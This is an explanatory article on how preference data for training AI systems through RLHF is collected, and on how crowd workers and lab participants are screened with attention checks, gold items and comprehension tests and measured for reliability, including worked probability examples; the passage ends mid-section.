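# Attention screening and engagement of crowd workers and supervised participants in preference-data collection

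## How is preference data collected, and from whom?

Preference data records which of two or more options a person judged better. Developers use it to train and evaluate AI systems, especially chatbots, because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can choose between two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a statistical model to these choices, then train the system to produce outputs that the model scores highly. The people who supply the choices are called annotators. Most work online for pay, unsupervised, so researchers screen them, using checks to decide whom to admit or remove and whose data to discard. A more expensive option is to have people work in a room with an experimenter.

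The modern form of training on human preferences dates from 2017, when *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated robots and Atari players. Contractors got one or two sentences of instruction, watched pairs of clips a second or two long, and clicked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per choice. Comparing text took much longer. *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a system to answer questions by searching the web, reports about ten minutes per comparison, which gives workers much more opportunity to skim.

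### From one comparison to a reward model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a language model to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first date ever and mentions only in a parenthesis that he had a girlfriend for three years. In his own summary, he writes that it is his first date after three years in a relationship and that he is terrified. In a trained model's summary, it is his first date ever and he is nervous and excited. An annotator who skims past the parenthesis can't tell which summary is more accurate.

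The annotators first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the post, which brought out ambiguities. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The researchers used these judgments to train a reward model, a language model with an extra output that gives each pair of post and summary a single score. Training adjusted the scores until the summaries people chose tended to score higher. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the summarizing model towards high scores, using outputs that no annotator had seen.

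Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgement per comparison, so there was usually no second judgement to check a careless one against. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank four to nine answers at a time to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so one careless ranking can add 36 doubtful comparisons to the training data.

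The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two options, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Suppose summary A has a score of 1.5 and summary B a score of 0.5. The formula turns this gap of 1 into a 73% chance of A being preferred. The chance would be 50% if the scores were equal and 95% if the gap were 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that only the gap matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts who will win.

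Training minimizes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. When A's score is 3 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.05 if the annotator picked A and 3.05 if the annotator picked B, about sixty times as much. A stray click on an easy pair can therefore have a large effect on the scores. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that every annotator, careful or not, has a 10% chance of answering at random, reasoning that people slip at a steady rate even when the better option is obvious. Under that assumption, the penalty never exceeds about 3, however wide the gap between the scores.

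The formula cannot distinguish between the possible reasons for a split vote. If annotators choose A over B 70% of the time, everyone may lean weakly towards A, or seven in ten may firmly prefer A and three firmly prefer B, or four in ten may have read both answers and chosen A while the other six clicked at random. The formula gives the same score gap, about 0.85, in all three cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal hidden groups of annotators with different tastes. It also notes that people's choices can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no set of scores can reproduce.

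### Who the annotators are

Researchers post tasks at a set price on open platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which closed to new customers in 2026, and workers take them. Collecting labels this way is fast. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) reports 127,080 labels from four batches on MTurk, each finished within a day of posting. Most of those tasks paid 22 or 39 cents, which the researchers estimated from reading speed would come to $10 an hour. Paying by the task encourages workers to rush and makes their working time hard to measure. In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (2022), workers earned $1.50 for reading a document and judging six summaries of it, and took 13.5 minutes on average. They told the researchers that people keep up to 25 tasks open in browser tabs, so some of that time probably went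 to other tasks.

The best-documented datasets for training language models come from contractors hired through freelance marketplaces or companies that manage annotators. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 through the marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI, selected them with a test, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour regardless of output, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers. Such close supervision is hard to maintain at scale. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), two vendors recruited and managed more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a smaller vendor contract costing about $500,000, with data arriving in weekly batches over six weeks and the buyer discarding a larger share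 of the early batches than of the later ones. The vendor may also set the pay. Scale AI bases it on the project, skill and regional cost of living, according to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024).

Supervised participants, often students, do the task in a lab or another room with an experimenter present. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, cite as advantages that the experimenter can correct misunderstandings on the spot and can see and control the surroundings. They knew of no RLHF study that had tested whether the controlled setting gives better feedback.

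| What the experimenter controls | Open platform | Contractors through a vendor | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Little: an account and the worker's own answers about age or education | Indirectly: the vendor vets people, and the buyer can ask for a degree or a language | Fully: the experimenter sees who sits down |
| Setting and distraction | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Room, device, noise, phones |
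| Pay | Price per task or per hour | Hourly wage, or a rate the vendor sets | Fee or course credit |
| Chance to ask questions | Messages, often after the work is done | Chat room or support desk, if the developer or vendor runs one | At once, in person |

None of these pools is a sample of the public. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, note that MTurk workers are younger and poorer than the US population, and that of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. Some crowd workers give false answers about themselves to protect their privacy, so the make-up of a pool is uncertain.

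### Four causes of a bad label

Eckman and colleagues compare annotation to answering a survey. A careful respondent understands the question, recalls relevant information, forms a judgement and matches it to one of the options. Errors can occur at any of these steps, and it helps to distinguish four causes because they need different remedies.

Annotators may not be paying attention. Survey researchers call it satisficing when people take the first acceptable option to save effort, and straightlining when they pick the same position every time. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated items in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot answers. One annotator had rated the same answer 47 out of 100 one time and 1 another time. The answer repeated the user's prompt word for word, so the 1 is reasonable, but the 47 suggests that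 the annotator had not read it.

Some annotators read carefully but answer the wrong question. They may have skipped the instructions, as survey respondents often do when they think they already know what a term means. The instructions may also leave a term undefined. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another.

An annotator can also understand the task but be unable to do it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of someone who rewards a confident tone in a wrong answer. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a case in which annotators could not judge depth in flat video, so the reward function fitted to their choices did not capture the behaviour the designers wanted. For an earlier NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (*HelpSteer2*, 2024) removed prompts containing code because their annotators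 lacked the expertise to judge the answers.

Finally, annotators may have no settled preference to record. People often form an opinion only when asked, from whatever comes to mind. One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting back, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another; the reply can seem balanced or evasive depending on the reader's mood. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which an annotator's ratings of identical material differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot.

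Those counts depend on the researchers' interpretation of each case, and the greeting could just as well have come from someone moving a slider without looking. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items. If so, screening can't remove all inconsistency, because attention checks can catch skimming and comprehension quizzes can catch misreading, but some annotators may have no opinion on the item.

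### Measuring reliability without an answer key

A choice between two summaries usually has no right answer to check it against. Lambert adds that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong. Researchers therefore infer label quality from consistency.

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that how much consistency to expect from annotators depends on their role. If they stand in for the developers, who lack the time to judge every case, it makes sense to compare their labels with the developers' own. If they are witnesses to some fact, agreement among them is a good sign. But if they represent the public, they should disagree wherever the public does, so low agreement is not a fault.

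Intra-rater reliability is how consistently an annotator gives the same judgement when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people recruited on Prolific compared chatbot answers to their own past questions, and ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 73.9% for the 46 comparisons where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% for the 29 where they had called it slightly better. A difference in this direction is expected, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. Participants were judging answers to their own questions, so unfamiliarity with the subject probably doesn't explain the inconsistency.

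Inter-rater reliability is how far different annotators agree on the same items. Its simplest measure is percentage agreement: InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The trouble is that two people who click at random between two options already agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement is 50%, then 72.6% agreement gives a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chance agreement is higher when annotators favor the same option. If two annotators each pick the left-hand option 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of items by chance, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17.

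Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to more. A weighted kappa counts large disagreements on a scale more heavily than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that allows for many annotators and missing judgements. *WorldJen* (2026), in which seven annotators compared video generators, reported 66.9% agreement but an alpha of only 0.273. For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the items. If the items account for 3 units of variance, and differences between annotators plus random error account for 1, the intraclass correlation is 0.75.

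A high value on any of these measures shows that annotators are consistent, but they can consistently make the same mistake. Two people who both trust a confident tone will agree on the confident wrong answer, and someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look reliable when items are repeated. Lambert lists biases that many annotators share, including preferences for long answers and for answers that flatter the user.

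Data cleaning can also raise measured agreement. In HelpSteer2, the weighted kappa for helpfulness began at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines, kept only the three annotations per item that agreed best, and had the vendor remove annotators who often disagreed with others. Dropping the items still in dispute raised it to 0.791, by which point about half of all annotations had been removed. The successor dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, has a kappa of 0.89, which Wang and colleagues also computed after discarding outlying annotations and disputed items. Some of these gains surely reflect clearer instructions and better annotators, but some come simply from removing the disagreements before calculating agreement.

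Low agreement doesn't prove carelessness either. The researchers who designed the Reddit task, and who presumably paid attention, agreed with one another only 73% of the time. On comparisons they had discussed, they agreed about 95% of the time. The higher figure could mean that they pointed out things their colleagues had missed, or that they simply persuaded one another.

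## What checks are used to screen annotators, and what does each one detect?

Researchers can measure agreement only after people have labelled the data, and low agreement may reflect honest differences of taste. Screening checks therefore use material on which taste shouldn't matter, such as a question about the instructions or a comparison in which one answer is plainly off topic. No single check detects every cause of bad labels.

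| Check | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional manipulation check (an odd request hidden in the instructions) | Skipping the instructions | Reading the instructions, then skimming the items |
| Instructed response (an item that names the option to pick) | Clicking without reading | Skimming that still picks up a plain command |
| Gold item | Inattention; also misunderstanding or inability, if the item is hard enough | Any fault too subtle for the item to expose |
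| Pair of identical options | Clicking without reading; a habit of picking one side | A lucky "same" |
| Repeated item | Inattention or the lack of a settled preference, without showing which | Making the same mistake twice |
| Comprehension quiz | Misunderstanding the task | Understanding the task but not bothering |
| Ability test | Inability to make the judgement | Losing interest after the test |
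| Familiarity quiz | Ignorance of the subject | Looking up the answers |
| Written justification | Inattention and misunderstanding | Plausible reasons made up afterwards |
| Limits on speed or repeated answers | Rushing and straightlining | Inattention at a normal pace |

### Gates and later removal

Researchers can use most of these checks either to screen people before the task, so that those who fail never produce labels, or to discard the data of those who failed after collecting labels from everyone.

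The easiest check to apply uses the platform's own records. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) recruited MTurk workers to compare short clips from a driving game. They admitted only people in the United States who had completed at least 100 tasks and whose clients had approved at least 99% of their work. Such a record shows that earlier clients accepted the worker's submissions, possibly without checking them closely, but not whether the worker will understand a new task.

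A purpose-built screening task costs money, though usually not much. For *EGONORMIA*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) needed people to watch first-person videos and choose the most socially appropriate next action. They paid 350 Prolific workers $1 each to take a screening task, and 33% passed, so each person admitted cost about $3. The 3,095 annotations cost 40 cents each, or about $1,240 in total, so screening added a little over a quarter to that cost. Removing people after the study can waste more money, as when Knox and colleagues paid 143 people to do the whole study and kept the data of 50.

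People may concentrate on an entry test that decides whether they get the work, then become less careful once they have it. Removing annotators after the data is collected can catch those who gave up halfway through. But it also lets researchers look at the data before they decide how strict to be, and they may unintentionally choose the rule that gives the tidiest result.

### Checks for attention

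An instructional manipulation check might be a sentence in the middle of a long paragraph telling people to click the page's title instead of the "continue" button. Anyone who skips the paragraph clicks the button. An instructed-response item puts a similar instruction inside the task, such as "select 'slightly worse' for this question". Nobody can dispute the right answer, so a failure is good evidence that the person didn't read the instruction. Passing is weaker evidence of attention, because experienced crowd workers learn to scan for these items and an AI agent answering for a worker reads every sentence. Neither check shows whether someone reads two long answers before comparing them.

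Gold items come closer to the real work because they look like ordinary comparisons, but it is hard to find comparisons with a right answer when researchers want personal opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by people in five countries. The researchers told annotators to go by their own values and ignore what the company might want, so they couldn't mark anyone wrong for preferring a religious answer to a secular one. Their attention tests therefore checked only whether annotators chose the relevant answer. In one test, the user requests an essay for a high school science project, and only one of the four answers provides it. The other three are a recipe, a joke and a text about booking a cruise in the Mediterranean.

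Every annotator first completed ten training tasks. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in this phase, and Zhang and colleagues removed anyone who failed two or more. They also sorted annotators into groups of 500 from a single country and language, and let a group advance to the main collection only if its members passed at least 85% of their attention tests.

Both rules are lenient. If annotators did only the ten required tasks, they met about one attention test each on average, so most had little opportunity to fail two. Under the group rule, someone clicking at random among four answers passes a quarter of the time, so a group could reach 85% with a fifth of its members clicking at random if everyone else passed every test. The group rule can identify a bad batch of recruits, but it isn't much use for finding careless individuals in a decent one.

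Researchers can make a gold item without writing anything new by showing the same answer or clip twice. This check works best when the interface has a "same" button, as Knox and colleagues' did, because an attentive annotator will use it. If annotators must choose a side, one identical pair reveals nothing, but several can show a habit of clicking left.

Repeated items show whether an annotator makes the same choice when given a comparison again later, so they don't need a right answer. If the two sides are swapped on the repeat, someone who always clicks left will change their choice every time, whereas they would look perfectly consistent if the sides stayed put. Someone who clicks at random repeats the same choice half the time either way, so one repeat is weak evidence. Inconsistency can also come from attentive people who change their minds about close calls, as in the PRISM ratings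 that Ghafouri and colleagues examined. Repeating only comparisons that aren't close is therefore a better way to catch inattention.

Software can also look for signs of carelessness in the ordinary items. Two answers of 200 words each take about 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a worker who chooses after eight seconds can't have read both in full. The choice may still be sound, for example if one answer is in the wrong language. A long response time doesn't prove careful reading, because the worker may have been busy in another browser tab.

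Limits on repeated answers need similar care. If the better answer is equally likely to be on either side, an honest annotator who makes 100 comparisons has about a 9% chance of choosing the same side ten or more times in a row. A rule that removes people for one such run would therefore remove about 9% of honest annotators.

### Written justifications

Asking annotators to explain their preferences lets researchers check the reasons even when they can't judge the preferences themselves. For example, if an annotator says they chose answer B because it was shorter, but B is twice as long as the other answer, the false reason indicates a problem with the annotation.

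Zhang and colleagues relied heavily on written explanations to screen annotators. During training, annotators had to explain every choice. Trained auditors and the vendor's managers graded the explanations in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality, and a group could move on only if at least 85% were medium or high. In the main collection, annotators explained 28% of their choices. The researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, copied and pasted them, or seemed to have used AI to write them. Over the whole project, they removed more than 350 people for failing several quality or performance checks; 3,603 people took part.

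The audits took a lot of work and also limited participation to people who knew some English. Annotators in all five countries had to write their explanations in English so that the vendor's staff could read them, even when the conversation they were judging was in Hindi or Portuguese. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not represent people in places where English isn't spoken, which is a limitation for a dataset meant to capture a wide range of preferences.

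### Comprehension quizzes

An attentive person can still misunderstand the task, and there were many ways to misunderstand Knox and colleagues' driving game. The player drives through a small town, trying to make as much profit as possible. Roadblocks carry a penalty, driving over brick areas uses extra gas, and hitting a sheep brings a penalty and ends the game.

The researchers gave their subjects seven questions about these rules, with one point for a full answer and half a point for a partial one. For instance, a car that runs into a house stays where it is and is charged for the gas, and subjects who ticked only one of these two facts got half a point. Two of the questions asked whether it is ever a good choice to hit a roadblock or enter a brick area. The right answer to both is yes, in certain circumstances, because the detour may cost more.

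Knox and colleagues discarded the data of everyone who scored below 4.5. They chose this cut-off after looking at a histogram of the scores, aiming for high comprehension while keeping enough data to analyse. This compromise is reasonable and openly stated, but it means the cut-off doesn't mark a natural boundary between understanding and misunderstanding.

The quiz, which included a question about what happens when you hit a sheep, removed 58 of the 143 subjects. The researchers then removed anyone who had ever preferred a clip in which the car hits a sheep to one in which it doesn't, which was 35 of the remaining 85. Each check removed about 41% of the people it was applied to.

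Knox and colleagues interpret a preference for hitting a sheep as a sign of poor understanding or inattention. Some of these subjects may have understood the rules but stopped looking closely at the clips. Others may have made a single mistake, which was enough to exclude them. If a subject chooses wrongly 5% of the time and sees ten pairs in which only one clip shows a sheep collision, the chance of at least one error is about 40%. That chance grows with each additional pair, so the check can remove careful people because they did more comparisons.

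The sheep rule also depends on the game having a definite penalty for collisions. Outright factual errors could serve a similar purpose when annotators judge chatbot answers, but only if the annotators know enough to spot them.

### Ability tests and familiarity quizzes

In an ability test, candidates make a few judgements like those in the main task, and researchers compare them with answers agreed beforehand. For *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) needed human judgements of 600 pairs of chatbot answers. They recruited Prolific workers who were fluent in English and had a bachelor's degree and an approval rate of at least 99%. Candidates then judged ten examples that the researchers had written from their guidelines. They had to score more than 80%, which means at least nine right if the examples were equally weighted. If each example was a choice between two answers, as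 in the main task, someone clicking at random would pass about 1% of the time. The test yielded 21 annotators, who earned $15 an hour.

Jung and colleagues say the test is meant to find people who understand the guidelines and follow them carefully, so it covers comprehension and attention as well as ability. Rezaei and colleagues used a broader screen, in which candidates had to follow instructions, understand the terms used in the dataset, identify the best action and its justification, and write suitable actions of their own. Failing such a test is a good reason not to hire someone, but it doesn't show why they failed. A short explanation might be enough to help someone who misread the instructions, but not someone who lacks the skill.

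Pass rates vary widely. In Rezaei and colleagues' study, 33% passed. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry, 24 of 33 Prolific workers passed (73%). The *SafeTutors* workers read ten exchanges between a student and a tutor, confirmed or rejected a label for the kind of risk each one posed, and needed about eight right to pass. Confirming or rejecting a label is easier than writing an answer, and a guess is more likely to be right. The difference in pass rates may therefore be due more to the tests than to the people who took them.

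An ability test also needs an answer key, which the researchers usually write, so candidates pass by agreeing with the researchers on the test items. The test should select for this agreement if the annotators are meant to stand in for the developers. But if they are meant to represent the public, it may screen out people for holding views that the public also holds, unless nearly everyone agrees on the answers.

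Familiarity quizzes test what people know about the subject. In *A Good Talk Doesn't Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!*, Mondal, Garimella and colleagues (2026) studied whether videos generated from research papers help viewers understand the papers. Participants watched a video, answered questions about the paper, and rated the difficulty and effort involved. Viewers who lack the background may do badly even if the video is good, so before judging a paper's videos, participants had to correctly answer at least seven of ten questions about the knowledge the paper assumes. Of 35 people recruited through Upwork, 24 qualified.

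Mondal and colleagues used a language model for most of the work of preparing ten questions on each of twenty papers. For each paper, the model listed 8 to 15 background concepts, excluding the paper's own contributions, and dropped any that a short question couldn't test. It then wrote a question for each remaining concept and revised any that were too easy or too hard. It also wrote the answer key, without access to the paper. Two of the researchers checked the key for three of the papers. Another model, GPT-4o, marked participants' answers by meaning instead of exact wording.

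Participants wrote their answers, so they were unlikely to pass by guessing, but they could have looked the answers up. Mondal and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models, books or notes, and required them to acknowledge the instruction, but nobody watched them work. An error in the answer key could also fail someone who knew the subject, and the researchers checked the keys for only a few papers. The pass mark of seven allows for some such errors.

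This quiz also limits the sample to people with background knowledge. That makes the comparison between videos cleaner, but a video that works for these people may be hard for a beginner to follow. Mondal and colleagues suggest adjusting the screening criteria for studies of novices.

### Choosing a pass mark

Any pass mark lets in some careless workers and turns away some careful ones. We can calculate both error rates if we assume, for simplicity, that careless workers click at random and careful ones answer each gold item correctly 95% of the time.

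With four gold items of two options each, a random clicker gets all four right with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. There are four ways to get exactly three right, each with the same probability, so the chance of at least three is 31.25%. A careful worker gets all four right with probability 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. For at least three, the probability is

0.95⁴ + 4 × 0.95³ × 0.05 = 98.6%

Suppose 1,600 people apply and a fifth of them click at random. The table shows the average results under these two rules and under a third that requires eight correct answers out of ten.

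| Rule | Random clickers admitted, of 320 | Careful workers admitted, of 1,280 | Careful workers turned away | Careless share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 320 | 1,280 | 0 | 20% |
| All four right | 20 | 1,043 | 237 | 1.9% |
| At least three of four | 100 | 1,262 | 18 | 7.3% |
| At least eight of ten | 18 | 1,265 | 15 | 1.4% |

Requiring four correct answers out of four cuts the share of careless workers from 20% to 1.9%, but it rejects 18.5% of the careful ones. Allowing one mistake rejects only 1.4% of careful workers but admits five times as many random clickers. Which rule is better depends on how scarce good workers are and how much damage a careless one does. The ten-item test rejects fewer careful workers and admits fewer random clickers than either rule, so where researchers have time for more items, adding them is better than raising the pass mark on a short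 test. They may not have time, because ten realistic gold items would take more than an hour and a half at the ten minutes per comparison that WebGPT reports.

Adding answer options is an easier way to catch random clickers. With four options per item, as in Community Alignment's attention tests, a random clicker would get at least three of four items right only 5% of the time. Badly written gold items can screen out careful workers. If ambiguous wording lowers their accuracy to 85% per item, a rule requiring four correct answers out of four rejects nearly half of them.

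The first assumption is the weaker one, because few careless people click entirely at random. Suppose a skimmer gets 80% of the gold items right, which seems plausible when three of the four answers are about cruises, recipes and jokes. That person would get at least three of four items right 82% of the time. Easy gold items are good at catching people who don't read at all, but catching skimmers requires a difference that shows up only on a full reading, like the girlfriend in parentheses in the Reddit post. Careful people sometimes miss such details too, so harder items also reject more of them. The calculation also doesn't show whether people who pass go on to label well.

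### How often researchers report screening

For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on natural language processing (NLP). Only about one in eight of these tasks involved preference judgements, so the figures describe NLP annotation generally.

Researchers who use crowd workers now seem more likely to report screening them than they were before 2022. The papers reported screening crowd workers for 24.3% of all tasks in 2018–2021 and 17.9% in 2022–2025, while crowdsourcing fell from 46.7% of tasks to 25.0% as researchers turned to students, experts and other recruits. As a share of crowdsourced tasks, screening therefore rose from about 52% to 72%. These figures are rough, since a few of the screened tasks may have used a mix of crowd workers and others.

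However, a paper could count as reporting screening even if its only requirement was a certain approval rate on earlier jobs, with no check on whether workers understood the current task.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues separately recorded whether papers reported filtering out annotations or annotators afterwards. Papers reported doing so for 28.1% of tasks in the earlier period and 23.9% in the later one. These numbers are less certain than those for screening crowd workers. When two people independently coded a sample of papers, they agreed on whether a paper reported filtering only 66% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha 0.19), compared with 87% for screening (alpha 0.67). If trained readers can't agree on whether a paper describes filtering, the descriptions must often be vague.

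Researchers may have used a check without reporting it, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out. Even when a paper reports a pass mark, it is hard to interpret without the number of questions and answer options. A requirement of "at least 75% correct" admits 31% of random clickers if the test has four two-option questions, and 2% if it has twenty.

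## Does passing a check predict reliable judgements?

Researchers who screen participants with attention checks assume that people who pass also give better answers to the other questions. Testing this requires a second measure of quality that doesn't depend on the check, such as whether a well-known psychological effect appears in people's answers, or whether people give the same answer when a question is reworded. Most of these tests used questionnaires, so their results apply only loosely to comparisons of chatbot answers.

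### People who skip the instructions

In *Instructional manipulation checks*, Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) introduced the check that hides an odd request in the instructions. They first gave a paper version to students. Of those with no special interest in psychology, 28.7% failed, compared with 17.5% of students considering a degree in the subject and 14.0% of uninterested students who worked under supervision. The check probably measures effort, since motivation and supervision both lowered the failure rate.

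They then tested whether the check predicts anything else. At New York University, 213 people answered two short problems before reaching the check. In one, a friend offers to bring a cold soda to the beach, and participants state the most they would pay. Half read that the soda comes from a fancy resort, and half read that it comes from a run-down grocery store. In earlier research, people offered more for the same drink when it came from a resort. The two versions differ by only a few words, so someone skimming can easily miss the difference.

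In the whole sample, the source of the soda had no detectable effect on participants' offers. But 46% of participants had failed the check. Among those who passed, the effect was detectable, with average offers of $3.04 for soda from the resort and $2.05 for soda from the store. Those who failed offered $2.43 and $3.05, respectively. This reversed gap could easily be chance, because their offers had about seven times the variance of offers from those who passed.

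The evidence was weaker in the other problem, which asked whether people would go to a football game in freezing weather with a ticket they had either paid for or received free. Among those who passed the check, paying made people keener to go, but the effect just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The difference between passers and failers was not significant in either problem. Oppenheimer and colleagues attribute this to noise in the failers' answers, which is plausible for the soda problem but doesn't prove that the two groups differ.

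A personality questionnaire with statements worded in opposite directions provided firmer evidence. People who agree with one kind of statement should disagree with the other. The correlation between the two kinds was −0.57 among those who passed the check and −0.28 among those who failed (p < 0.01 for the difference). The two groups reported similar levels of motivation, so asking annotators whether they tried hard is a poor substitute for a check.

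In a second study, the check came first and participants had to repeat it until they passed. Of 144 participants, 50 failed at first; 35 of them passed on the second attempt, and one needed five. Those who had failed at first then offered $3.23 for the resort soda and $2.13 for the store soda, much like everyone else, and answered the opposite statements just as consistently. Failing the check therefore seems to show that someone hasn't read the instructions rather than that they can't give good data, which is a reason to give people a second chance instead of excluding them. However, the study had no group that failed and carried on without a prompt. It also took only about four minutes, so a prompt at the start may not keep people careful through an hour of comparisons.

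### Screening at the start

To find out what a screener removes, researchers have to let people who fail it continue. Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues did this in *Online panels in social science research* (2019) with 782 people from Prime Panels, which combines several market-research panels. The screener had four vocabulary questions, such as which word is most related to "moody", and 68% of people got all four right. Of those who did, 78% later passed all four attention checks in the survey, compared with 45% of those who had failed the screener.

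The difference is large, but the screener predicts individual results only roughly. It would have turned away 248 people, about 112 of whom went on to pass every attention check, and admitted 534, about 117 of whom failed at least one. Using it would have raised the share of people who passed every check from about 68% to 78%.

Passing later checks is also a limited measure of quality, since someone may just be good at checks. The personality questionnaire is more informative. Its extraversion items had a reliability (where 1 is perfect) of 0.83 among people who passed the screener and 0.58 among those who failed. The gap was smaller for openness (0.80 against 0.73).

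Classic experiments gave mixed results. In the trolley problem, people say whether they would sacrifice one person to save five, either by diverting a runaway trolley or by pushing a bystander in front of it. Among those who passed the screener, 89% would divert the trolley and 31% would push, a gap of 58 percentage points. Among those who failed, the gap was 42 points. In another problem, people choose between a safe and a risky plan for dealing with an epidemic, with the outcomes described as either lives saved or lives lost. The wording changed the share choosing the safe plan by 26.6 points among those who passed and 22.5 points among those who failed, and the difference between the groups was not significant. The value of screening therefore depends on the task, and some tasks give similar results even when participants are fairly careless.

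The vocabulary questions may also have removed attentive people with limited English. Of those who failed, 24% reported household incomes under $20,000, compared with 16% of those who passed, although careless people may have answered the income question inaccurately.

### Easy and hard checks

Chandler and colleagues also recruited 474 MTurk workers with an approval rate of at least 95% and at least 100 completed tasks. Of these workers, 94% passed the screener, and 90% of those who passed it also passed all four attention checks. Five years later, however, a similar approval requirement had almost no effect.

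*Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (Shimoni and Axelrod, 2025) reports data collected between May and September 2024. The main experiment included 305 workers recruited with no requirement, 296 with an approval rate of at least 95%, and 59 "Master workers", a status Amazon gives to people with a strong record across many tasks. Everyone rated eight statements about their phone use and a reworded version of each. One statement was about often thinking of the phone when not using it, and the reworded version was about pondering the phone when it isn't in hand. The researchers correlated each worker's answers to the two versions. A careful worker should score close to 1, while people who click at random should average about 0.

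Five attention checks were mixed in with the statements. Two were arithmetic problems, such as 17 − 12. Two others stated obvious truths, such as that a runner is likely to be tired after a marathon in extreme heat, and the last stated an obvious falsehood, that someone diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad.

| Workers | Share passing all five checks | Consistency of the whole group | Consistency of those who passed the sums and obvious truths | Consistency of those who passed all five |
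|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Under 20% | 0.11 | 0.16 | Below 0.5 |
| At least 95% approval | Under 20% | At most about 0.2 | At most about 0.2 | Below 0.5 |
| Master workers | At least 90% | About 0.7 | About 0.7 | About 0.7 |

Nearly everyone got the sums right, probably because a line of numbers stands out in a page of text, and removing those who didn't left consistency almost unchanged. Screening on the obvious truths removed about 60% of the workers in the first two groups but barely improved the data, probably because the right answer was to agree. Workers without Master status tended to give high ratings to everything, and someone who agrees with every statement will agree that the runner is tired. Only the cancer item detects that habit. Gold items in a comparison task would have the same weakness if the good answer were always on the left.

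Requiring 95% approval made no significant difference at any level of checking. Shimoni and Axelrod cite an earlier finding that almost every MTurk worker meets this threshold, possibly because clients rarely reject work. The Master workers they asked had an average approval rate of 99.67%, so a much higher threshold might work better.

Ordinary workers who passed the strictest combination of checks were still less consistent than Master workers, and that combination excluded more than four fifths of the sample. When Shimoni and Axelrod repeated the experiment with 647 new people and a questionnaire about boredom, workers who passed all five checks came closer to the Masters. Overall, a long record of monitored work predicted consistency better than a few check items did. However, Amazon doesn't publish its criteria for Master status, and the Masters were on average more than ten years older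 than the other workers, so it isn't clear why they were more consistent.

### Tests of ability

None of these studies involved annotation, but *Knowing Your Annotator* (Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) did. Participants watched 30 one-minute clips of shooting games and turned a mouse wheel up or down as the player seemed more or less engaged. Beforehand, everyone took two one-minute tests with known answers, using the wheel to follow the brightness of a green screen and then the pitch of a tone.

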